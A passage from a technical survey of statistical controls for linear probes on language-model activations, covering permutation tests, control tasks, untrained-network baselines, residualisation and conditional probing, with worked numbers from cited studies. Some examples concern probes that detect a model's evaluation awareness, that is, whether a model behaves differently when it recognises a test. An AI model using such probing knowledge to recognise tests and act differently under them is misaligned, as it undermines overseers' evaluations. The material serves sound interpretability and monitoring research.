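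Heidari and colleagues nonetheless say their control confirms that the separability is specific to evaluation awareness. It shows only that the separability is specific to their direction, which is a weaker claim. They acknowledge that the MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these differences because its 16 training pairs were matched for them. Matching makes the direction less likely to have picked up length during training, but the test prompts can still introduce a confound, as with the Simple Contrastive questions. Unlike adding more random directions, scoring the same 200 prompts by length and by word counts would show how well those differences alone separate them.

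## Shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks

A random control direction is one kind of null comparison, in which the researcher replaces one part of a study with something random, keeps the rest, and measures how much of the score remains. This control randomises only the direction and keeps the activations and labels. Other nulls randomise the labels, the model's weights, or the examples used to build the direction. A probe can easily beat one of these nulls and still fail to beat another.

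### Why a random direction can't reveal overfitting

A random direction isn't trained, so it can't overfit. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 100 prompts whose activations have 8,192 coordinates, and mistakenly reports its accuracy on those same prompts. Because there are so many more coordinates than prompts, the probe's accuracy will almost always be 100%, even if the activations contain no information about the label. Random directions will score about 50% on the same prompts, so the probe will look excellent by comparison even when its result is worthless.

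Retraining the probe on shuffled labels exposes the mistake. Shuffling reassigns the existing labels to the prompts at random, which keeps each class the same size but removes any connection between labels and prompts. The retrained probe will also reach 100%, which shows that the original score came from fitting alone. Shuffling also exposes less obvious errors, such as picking the layer by its test score, because shuffled runs that repeat that choice gain the same unfair advantage.

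### The permutation test

Repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation test. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used one for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 100 prompts were requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as drafting an unkind message. In 42 cases the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering, and the probe had to predict this from the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything. The test works as follows:

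1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the score. Here the procedure was a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, plus a second, nested cross-validation to choose how strongly to shrink the weights.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts.
3. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including every choice that depends on the data, and record the new score.
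4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 N times, and count the number k of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one.
5. Compute p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

The formula is the same as for random directions. If the labels have no connection with the activations, the real labelling is just one more shuffle. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1, so it ranks first with probability 1/(N + 1). Without the added 1s, p would be 0 whenever no shuffled run reached the real score, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

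Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each of 20 layers. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracies on the two classes and is 0.5 by chance, peaked at 0.866. From layer 16 onward, the probe trained on the real labels scored higher than all 200 trained on shuffled labels, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The probe already scored 0.63 at layer 0, but Jalal-Kamali claims significance only from layer 4 onward, so with 100 prompts a probe can evidently score 0.63 by chance.

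A p-value of 0.005 at one layer is weaker evidence when 20 layers were tested. The usual conservative correction multiplies it by 20, giving 0.10, which is the lowest corrected value that 200 shuffles can produce. A better solution is to apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record only the best score. In this study the correction hardly matters, because chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 and the peak is about seven standard deviations above 0.5.

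The same method would show how much selection contributed to the result in the evaluation-awareness study, where Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 480 probes on 400 prompts. A researcher could shuffle the 400 labels, pick the best of the same 480 sets of scores, and repeat this a thousand times without running the model again. This would preserve the similarity between probes at neighbouring layers exactly, whereas random directions can only approximate it.

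Shuffling labels one by one can make the test too easy to pass if the data contain near-duplicates. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort vocabulary tokens into categories of meaning, using the vectors that the small model Pythia-160M uses to score each possible next token. For 37% of the positive test tokens, a variant of the same word was in the training set. When the researchers kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the median accuracy fell only from 0.874 to 0.841, but the classifier for one category, nouns for relations, fell to chance. Shuffling labels individually would give variants of a word unrelated labels, so the shuffled runs wouldn't benefit from the duplicates as the real run does. Shuffling whole groups of variants together avoids this problem.

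The permutation test doesn't rule out confounds such as prompt length and vocabulary, because shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with these features. A probe that reads only length will beat the shuffled runs whenever length predicts the label. For this reason, *From Representation to Readout* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a text was in a model's training data, counts a probe as informative only if it beats a text-only classifier and the probe with shuffled labels stays at chance.

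### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new text, so held-out accuracy stays at chance however powerful the probe is, and it can't measure how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore made the labels random but consistent. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence, in both the training and test data.

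A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occur in the training data, which limits its accuracy. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. The table gives their results as percentages.

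| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units barely reduces its accuracy and more than triples its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, lowered the large MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

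Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the words, but not that it did so on the real task. A selectivity of 26.0 also doesn't mean that 26.0 points of the accuracy come from grammar.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption, which implies that a probe should do equally well on the control task whatever representation it is trained on. They trained probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. They also tried a method without a separate classifier, in which the model itself predicts the tag from the text and a series of learned vectors placed before it. The table gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task and selectivity.

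| Method | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 / 48.8 / 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 / 3.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 / 69.6 / 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 / 2.2 |
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 / 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 / 5.5 |

All three methods do much worse on the control task when the weights are random, so control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. The trained model evidently makes words easier to identify, which raises control accuracy. Part of the drop may also be due to short training, because Li and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass over the data, and a probe may need longer to learn from the activations of a random network.

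Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model but the best by accuracy on the random network, where lower accuracy is better, because it learns almost nothing there beyond the most common tag.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe has a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, and they attribute the difference to words being easier to identify from the first. A difference in selectivity between layers or models may therefore only mean that words are harder to identify from one of them. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same activations.

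### Aiming a control at a named confound

Most probes for language models classify whole prompts, and each prompt usually occurs only once. The probe therefore cannot memorise labels for repeated inputs, as it could with single words. A control task must then base its labels on something else, ideally the property the researcher suspects the probe is relying on.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They copied the activation of each reasoning token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. An activation counts as "recovering" if the second run gives the correct answer. A linear probe predicts this label from the activation with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. But activations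 from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so they suspected that a probe could score well by estimating how far along a token is.

They trained two kinds of control probe. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label and keeps the overall share of recovering activations unchanged. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the questions that recover there are random, so the only real pattern the control probe can learn is the relationship between position and success.

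| Labels | Llama AUROC | Qwen AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position accounts for little of the result. A probe can partly identify positions (0.615), but doing so helps only slightly with the real labels (0.552). The real probe beat the second control in all 25 tasks for both models. Its smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where it scored only 0.524.

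Both controls also break the link between a question and its labels, so the real probe's result might come partly from detecting easy questions, for which many activations recover the answer. Shuffling the labels within each question instead of within each position would test this.

The second design also works for prompt length. The researcher sorts the prompts into narrow length bands, shuffles the labels within each band and retrains the probe. In the earlier example, harmful prompts average 60 tokens and harmless ones 30, with a standard deviation of 20. If the two classes are equally common, about three quarters of the 60-token prompts are harmful, both before and after the shuffle. Length still predicts the shuffled labels with an AUROC of 0.86, so a probe that uses only length can reach that score. If the probe trained on the real labels does no better, the result is no evidence that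 it detects anything beyond length. Shuffling changes nothing in a band that contains only one class, so the test needs lengths at which both classes occur. He and colleagues used a similar control for their vocabulary classifiers, shuffling labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other properties.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. A probe on its activations uses the real prompts and labels, so the probe's score shows how well a classifier can do without anything the model learned in training.

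Probes can recover a lot from an untrained network. He and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-6.9B before its first training step. In one task, the probe has to tell whether the first or the second name is the recipient in prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". The probe was 92% accurate. Word counts can't explain this, because each prompt has a counterpart with the same words in a different order and the opposite label. Random weights evidently preserve some information about word order, which makes the untrained network a stronger baseline here than a bag of words.

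On three tasks that compare two numbers, probes reached 86% to 89% accuracy on the untrained network and 99% to 100% on the trained one. The same numbers appear in the training and test prompts, so a probe can learn a value for each number separately. He and colleagues therefore don't take the near-perfect score as evidence that the model represents the comparison. Two of their other controls could not have revealed this problem. Probes with shuffled labels stayed below 56% on all three tasks, and probes trained on a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, the same size as the activations, tested whether the classifier could succeed with unrelated inputs.

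Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found the same gap between the shuffled-label and untrained-network baselines. They added a vector to the activations of one of nine sentences in a prompt, then trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the last token. In OLMo 3 32B before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels and 11.1% for guessing. The shuffled-label result rules out luck and overfitting, and the 37.2% shows that the architecture alone carries part of the signal to the end of the prompt. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3%, although the model was still at chance when asked to identify the sentence itself.

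Probe accuracy depends heavily on how much of the network is random. Hewitt and Liang used a version of ELMo with trained word vectors and random weights above them, and a linear probe on it tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, including the word vectors, and their probes reached at most 47.9%. The two studies differ in other ways too, but trained word vectors already contain much of the information needed to tag parts of speech.

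Failing to beat an untrained network isn't conclusive either. Probes on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, barely above those on a version with random upper layers. But their selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the random version. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer depend less on recognising words and must use something the model learned.

Beating an untrained network shows that training made the label easier to read, but not that the probe reads the intended property. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Mistral-7B to identify the genre of a passage, such as narrative, instructions or code, and compared them with probes on a copy with random weights. They take a better score on the trained model as proof that the probes don't rely on spurious correlations. But training can make surface properties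 easier to read too. For example, the massive activations of trained models can make a mean-pooled score depend on prompt length, and a randomly initialised network probably lacks them. A probe on the trained model could then score higher because it reads length better.

Jalal-Kamali replaced the model with a different trained one. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not produced any of the responses, predicted with 0.72 balanced accuracy whether the 70-billion-parameter model would ask a clarifying question. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and a small model's activations reflect that. The probe on the large model scored about 0.14 higher. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that this margin may come from the large model's own tendency to ask or from a more detailed representation of the same ambiguity.

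### Directions from random example sets

Another null uses the same method to build a direction, but from meaningless examples. It comes from research on image classifiers, where Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To obtain a vector for stripes, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then compute the share of zebra images for which a small step along this direction raises the network's score for "zebra". If stripes are irrelevant to zebras, the share should be about 0.5.

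Kim and colleagues point out that a random set of images also yields a vector. They therefore retrain the concept vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average share differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares against random concept vectors instead, each built from two random sets of images.

The t-test turned out to be far too lenient. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, applied it to pairs that should be unrelated, such as colour and the class "apron", and every pair came out significant. They attribute this to the test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Suppose, for example, that these scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 500 independent scores then has a standard error of only 0.0045,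 so an average of 0.52 would count as highly significant, even though about a third of meaningless vectors score below 0.4 or above 0.6.

Pfau and colleagues instead shuffle the labels of the concept images, rebuild the vector, and rank the real score among the shuffled ones. With their own variant of the sensitivity score, this gave false positives in 5% of cases for colour and 13% for texture, and in none after correction for multiple tests. They chose the unrelated pairs by intuition, so some of the "false" positives could be real. Their formula also doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator, so a concept that scores higher than all 500 shuffles gets p = 0 instead of 1/501.

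The equivalent null for a difference-of-means probe is the difference between the average activations of two random sets of prompts. This is a covariance-matched random direction, as is the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

### Directions built from unrelated labels

The examples in a random set share no particular property, so directions computed from random sets represent no particular concept. Tsatsos instead built controls from real distinctions unrelated to safety. He wanted to know whether distilling a base model, that is, training it on a stronger model's outputs, changes its difference-of-means direction for unsafe requests by an unusual amount. The direction rotated by 30.5° to 35.1°, but it's hard to tell whether that is a lot without a comparison.

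Tsatsos computed 38 further directions from the same XSTest prompts. For 35 of them, he split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way and labelled each prompt by its set. The other three labels were whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median. These directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group splits in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, and the length direction rotated more than the safety direction in all four. Tsatsos concludes only that the rotation isn't specific to safety.

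The 35 splits provide less evidence than 35 independent splits would, because all of them are combinations of the same eight group averages and so lie in a space of at most seven dimensions.

These controls concern rotation and don't test what the safety probe detects. A researcher could test this by scoring safe and unsafe prompts along each of the 38 directions. If the length direction separated the two groups as well as the safety direction did, the probe's score would not be evidence that it detects harm. The contextless probe in the evaluation-awareness study is this kind of control, using a direction for the unrelated distinction between Yes and No answers.

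### Which explanation each null excludes

The table lists the explanations a researcher can rule out when a probe clearly beats each null. The last column shows how each null applies to a probe that reads only prompt length, on data where length predicts the label.

| Null | Kept | Randomised or replaced | Explanation excluded | Would a length detector pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Activations, labels | Direction | Almost any direction would do as well | Yes |
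| Shuffled labels, whole procedure rerun | Activations, training procedure | Label of each prompt | Overfitting, selection or luck | Yes |
| Labels shuffled within length bands | Activations, training procedure, link between length and label | Label of each prompt within its band | Length alone | No |
| Control task with one label per word | Activations, type of probe | Label of each word | The probe memorised a label for each word | Yes |
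| Gaussian features | Labels, type of probe | Activations | The classifier succeeds with unrelated inputs | Yes |
| Untrained network | Prompts, labels, architecture | Model weights | The text and the architecture suffice without training | Only if training makes length easier to read |
| Directions from random example sets | Activations, method of building the direction | Examples | The method gives such scores with any examples | Yes |
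| Directions from unrelated labels | Activations, prompts, method of building the direction | Property that defines the classes | The chosen unrelated distinctions do as well | Not if length is one of them |

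## Testing what a probe adds to its baseline

A probe with a higher AUROC than a prompt-length baseline may detect the intended property, or it may combine length with other surface properties. Comparing the two AUROCs can't show which, and a probe that uses only surface properties can pass most randomised controls. More direct tests remove the surface property from the activations, measure how much adding the probe improves the baseline, or compare prompts that share the surface property.

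### Why comparing two AUROCs is not enough

Suppose two cues separate the classes by d₁ and d₂, and their scores have a correlation of r within each class. If the scores are Gaussian, the best weighted sum of the two has

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)/(1 − r²).

If the cues are independent, r is zero and the squares add. The combined AUROC of 0.63 for prompt length and special characters in the evaluation-awareness study assumes independence. The two are probably correlated, since longer prompts tend to contain more special characters. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined AUROC would be 0.61.

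Matching the probe's 0.816 would take about fifteen independent cues of this strength. Adding a single independent cue with an AUROC of 0.80 to length and special characters would also be enough. Such cues exist in these data, because Noël's word-based classifier reached 0.993 on the same prompts. The probe's lead over the two counts could therefore come from other surface properties.

A probe with a lower AUROC than its baseline may also still add information to it. Suppose length has a d′ of 1.5 (AUROC 0.86), and a probe detects harm independently of length with a d′ of 1 (AUROC 0.76). The probe scores 0.10 below the baseline, but combining the two gives a d′ of 1.80 and an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.04 higher than length alone.

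### Selection over layers

Prompt length gets one attempt, while a probe usually gets one per layer. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative prompts, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋)),

which gives the earlier figure of 0.029 for 200 prompts of each kind. The best of 80 independent chance results is on average 2.4 standard errors above 0.5, or about 0.57. A random control direction scored at a single layer has no such advantage, so up to 0.07 of the gap between it and the best of 80 probes could come from selection alone.

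The number of layers is the right count here because Nguyen and colleagues didn't choose the training set purely by its score on these prompts. In the revised paper, they preferred the Simple Contrastive probe because it generalised best to other datasets, although a probe trained on the SAD questions themselves reached 0.829.

For a probe that does carry information, the bias is probably smaller. The standard error at an AUROC of 0.816 is about 0.021. Even if all 80 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, selection would add only about 0.05, which would put the true AUROC near 0.76. Neighbouring layers make similar errors on the same prompts, so the bias should be lower than that. Selection therefore can't explain the probe's lead over the length baseline, but it matters when a probe leads by only a few hundredths.

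Selecting the best baseline offsets part of the advantage a probe gains from selecting the best layer. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four text-based baselines, and warns that this gives a slightly positive margin even when the activations contain no extra information. If all the scores were independent and had the same true value, the best layer would average about 2.0 standard errors above that value and the best baseline about 1.0, for an expected margin of about one standard error. Layers resemble each other, so the actual bias is smaller, but a margin of one or two percentage points may still be due to selection.

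### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias by never choosing settings on the prompts used for the final score. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco used it for a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B's code will pass its tests. The probe reads the last prompt token, before the model writes anything. The procedure is:

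1. Split the 444 programming tasks at random into an outer training set (80%) and an outer test set (20%).
2. Split the outer training set into five parts. For each of 40 combinations of eight layers and five regularisation strengths, train on four parts and score the fifth, rotating until every part has served as the fifth.
3. Retrain the combination with the best average score on the whole outer training set.
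4. Score it once on the outer test set.
5. Repeat with 50 random outer splits and average the results.

The average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Layer 30 scored best in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The eight layers' validation scores differed by only 0.005, so picking the best one gave little advantage here. The choice would matter more across 80 layers of very different quality, or with fewer prompts.

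The average AUROC was 0.881, with a reported 95% interval of ±0.008. This interval treats the 50 splits as independent, but they all reuse the same 444 tasks. The usual approximation for 178 passing and 266 failing tasks gives about ±0.035, which better indicates how much the result would vary with a new set of tasks.

A simpler procedure is enough for difference-of-means probes that are built on one dataset and scored on another. The researcher can choose the layer using half of the 400 evaluation-awareness prompts, score the probe on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This requires no further runs of the model.

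### Paired bootstrap intervals

Two predictors scored on the same prompts share much of their sampling error. If the test set contains unusually easy prompts, both scores rise. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this shared error and can hide a real difference.

A paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation between the errors in the probe's and the baseline's AUROCs. The researcher resamples the test set with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the new sample and records the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. Suppose the two AUROCs differ by 0.04, each has a standard error of 0.025, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The difference has a standard error of 0.025·√(2 × 0.2), or 0.016, so it is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Treating the errors as independent would give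 a standard error of 0.035 and put the same difference only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

If the data contain several examples from one source, each draw has to keep them together. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models that each attempted about 36,000 mathematics problems about four times, producing 144,000 reasoning traces per model. Some problems are much harder than others, so the researchers resampled problems instead of traces. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The best baseline without activations used eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of sentences that check earlier work, and reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the paired difference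 in AUROC was 0.035, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.039.

With this much data, even a tiny advantage would be statistically significant. Subhnil and colleagues therefore decided in advance that a probe had to beat its baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. Neither probe did. Both would have met that threshold against a weaker baseline, a logistic regression on the same eleven features, which scored 0.755 and 0.738.

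### Residualisation

The most common way to remove a surface property is residualisation. For length, the researcher fits a separate regression for each activation coordinate x_j on the training prompts and subtracts its prediction:

x_j′ = x_j − (a_j + b_j·T),

where T is the number of tokens. Each new coordinate is uncorrelated with length on the training prompts, and so is every linear score computed from them. The regressions have to be refitted for each training set, since fitting them on all the data would let the test prompts influence the probe.

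Di Cicco did this for all 2,560 coordinates of Qwen3-4B and repeated the nested procedure.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original activations | 0.881 |
| Probe after removing length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The probe keeps most of its accuracy. A nonlinear trace of length could remain in the activations, but it is unlikely to explain the 0.842, because none of the nonlinear models Di Cicco trained on length alone (a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a small neural network) beat 0.657. The test doesn't cover other properties of the tasks, such as their difficulty.

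The drop of 0.039 doesn't mean that the original probe hardly used length. In a Gaussian model where the activations record length exactly, the squared correlation between the label and the best linear score splits into two parts:

R²(activations) = R²(length) + R²(activations without length).

We can convert an AUROC to d′ and then to R² with the formula R² = q·d′²/(1 + q·d′²), where q is the product of the two classes' shares, here 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. This gives an R² of 0.40 for the original probe and 0.07 for length. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.33, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.843. The observed AUROC is 0.842, about what we would expect if the original probe made full use of length.

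The same split applies when the baseline is much richer than length. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, studied probes that predict a place's coordinates from Llama-2-7B's activations for its name. His baseline was static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it usually occurs with. The probe explained 88% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and the static vectors alone explained 50% to 59%. After he removed from the activations everything that the static vectors could linearly predict, the probe explained 27% to 39%, close to the difference between the two scores.

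Barenholtz also checked that this loss didn't come simply from removing variance. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions, or using static vectors assigned to the wrong places, barely changed the result. A residualisation study should include controls like these, because removing any large amount of variance could damage a probe.

### How residualisation can remove real signal

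Residualisation can weaken a coordinate that does not depend on length. In the earlier dataset, harmful prompts average 60 tokens and harmless ones 30, with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose a coordinate averages +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to length within each class. Its d′ is 2 and its AUROC is 0.92.

Although the coordinate does not measure length, a regression over all the prompts gives a slope of 0.024 per token if the classes are equally common, because harmful prompts have both higher values and more tokens. Subtracting 0.024·T shrinks the gap between the class means from 2 to 1.28, raises the standard deviation to 1.11, and lowers the AUROC to 0.79.

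Fitting the slope within the classes avoids this. The researcher subtracts each class's mean from both the coordinate and the length before fitting, which gives a slope of zero here and leaves the coordinate unchanged. The method still removes a coordinate that only records length, because that coordinate has the same slope within each class as across them. It needs labels only for the training prompts. Di Cicco fitted the slopes across both classes. Under the Gaussian model above, within-class slopes would have given about 0.87 instead of 0.842.

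No choice of slope helps if the surface property is part of the intended one, or if the two almost always occur together. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines this problem for the scores that reward models and other automated judges assign to texts. It simulates a score made up of the intended quality, a surface feature and noise. When quality and the surface feature were unrelated, residualisation raised the score's AUROC for quality from 0.783 to 0.951. When their correlation was 0.8, it lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.737. In both cases the residualised score no longer predicted the surface feature, so you can't tell whether residualisation also removed quality by checking that it removed the surface feature.

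Residualisation had the same drawback on real data. In all seven observational datasets where it helped on examples that a surface-only classifier got wrong, it reduced accuracy on the full dataset. In one of them, the AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.880. A lower score after residualisation therefore doesn't prove that the probe relied on a confound.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Residualisation removes only linear relationships, so much of a property can survive in nonlinear form. In an extreme example, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports applying LEACE, a method that guarantees no linear classifier can recover a chosen property, to an activation of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe for the property then scored an AUROC of only 0.47, but a small neural network reached 0.96.

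Linear removal can even make a property easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Weon and Kang used a nonlinear probe to recover a surface-only classifier's decision from the score. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.581 before residualisation to 0.827 afterwards. This can happen if, for example, length shifts a coordinate's mean and also widens its spread, because subtracting the mean leaves values whose size still depends on length.

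Nonlinear traces of length that remain after linear residualisation usually matter less for a linear probe, because it can't use most of them. It can still use a curved relationship if different coordinates respond to different ranges of length. Including squared length (T²) in the regressions removes some of this curvature. A researcher can also train a nonlinear model to predict length from the residualised activations. If it succeeds, the residualised probe's score can still depend on length, especially if the probe is nonlinear.

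### Adding the probe to the baseline

Adding the probe to the baseline directly measures what it contributes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, contrast two ways of comparing a representation φ with a baseline B. The usual comparison subtracts two separate scores:

score(φ) − score(B).

Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and another on both together:

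score(B and φ) − score(B).

"Conditional probing: measuring usable information beyond a baseline" gives the example of a representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation predicts parts of speech worse than the word alone, and the usual comparison, which subtracts the baseline's performance from the representation's, gives a negative result. Conditional probing gives a positive result because it measures how much the representation improves predictions when added to the word, and the representation provides the part of speech for ambiguous words.

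Hewitt and colleagues measure the gain in bits. For a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, the remaining uncertainty about a label Y given an input R is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can achieve:

H(Y | R) = min over f of the average of −log₂ f(Y | R).

The gain is H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ). In theory it can't be negative, since a probe can always give φ zero weight, but in practice it can be if the larger probe overfits limited training data.

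Their results for ELMo show that the choice of comparison can change a conclusion. In the usual comparison, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits about broad parts of speech to the word embedding, and its second layer added 0.16. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So about half of the apparent decline between the layers was in information the word embedding already contained.

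To test what a prompt-level probe adds to its baseline, the researcher fits a small classifier on length, character counts and any other surface features, then refits it with the probe's score as one extra input. The probe's scores must come from prompts it wasn't trained on. Otherwise they will look more accurate than they are, and the refitted classifier will give them too much weight.

Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the eleven text features, which raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger one. The combined AUROC for the smaller model was 0.815, compared with 0.814 for the probe alone, so the text features evidently add almost nothing to the probe. If the probe and the text features were independent, the Gaussian formula would give a combined AUROC of about 0.88.

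The researchers also regressed five properties out of the probe's score, including trace length and problem difficulty. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. A model can fail because a problem is difficult, so removing difficulty may also have removed real information about whether the answer is correct.

### When the baseline has too little weight

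A classifier that combines activations and surface features can fail for technical reasons. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin used a probe to predict whether the model would answer a logic question correctly. The probe's input was 24,576 activation values from several layers and passes, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by that point.

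In earlier versions of the study, Kirin combined the activations and surface features with principal component analysis, which compresses the inputs into the directions along which they vary most. The few surface features received only 0.011% of the weight because there were 24,576 activation values. The combined classifier was therefore almost the same as the probe alone, and subtracting the baseline's score from its score compared the probe with the baseline instead of measuring what the probe adds to it. Kirin corrected this by compressing only the activations and adding the surface features afterwards.

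The table gives AUROCs for two sets of questions. Token confidence is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The question features include prompt length and the number of proof steps. Only the last row uses the corrected method.

| Questions | Baseline | Baseline alone | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
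| Second set | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Second set | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

The mistake hardly matters when the baseline is token confidence alone, because that baseline performs near chance and contributes little. When the baseline also includes the question features, the uncorrected method would have given a gain of about 0.002, while the corrected method gives 0.053.

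The choice of baseline has a larger effect on the gain. Most of the apparent gain on the second set disappears once the baseline includes features related to difficulty. On the first set, adding proof length and prompt length to the baseline reduces the gain from 0.243 to 0.073. Conditional probing accounts only for the properties in the baseline, so a positive gain may still come from a surface property that the researcher left out.

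The remaining gain of 0.053 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin found that the result depended on how the computer broke ties when dividing the questions for cross-validation. Across 31 random orders, the gain varied from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in only 16. A bootstrap on one fixed division doesn't include this variation.

### Matching

Matching holds a surface property constant, so the researcher doesn't have to fit a regression and risk estimating its slope incorrectly. For length, the researcher pairs each positive prompt with a negative one of nearly the same length and counts how often the probe ranks the pair correctly. A probe that relies only on length ranks about half the pairs correctly, even if its score depends on length in a complicated way.

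Matching the classes on length discards data. If two equally large classes have Gaussian lengths, one-to-one matching can keep at most about 45% of each class when d′ is 1.5, and about 13% when d′ is 3. The remaining prompts may also be unusual, since they are the shortest of the long class and the longest of the short one.

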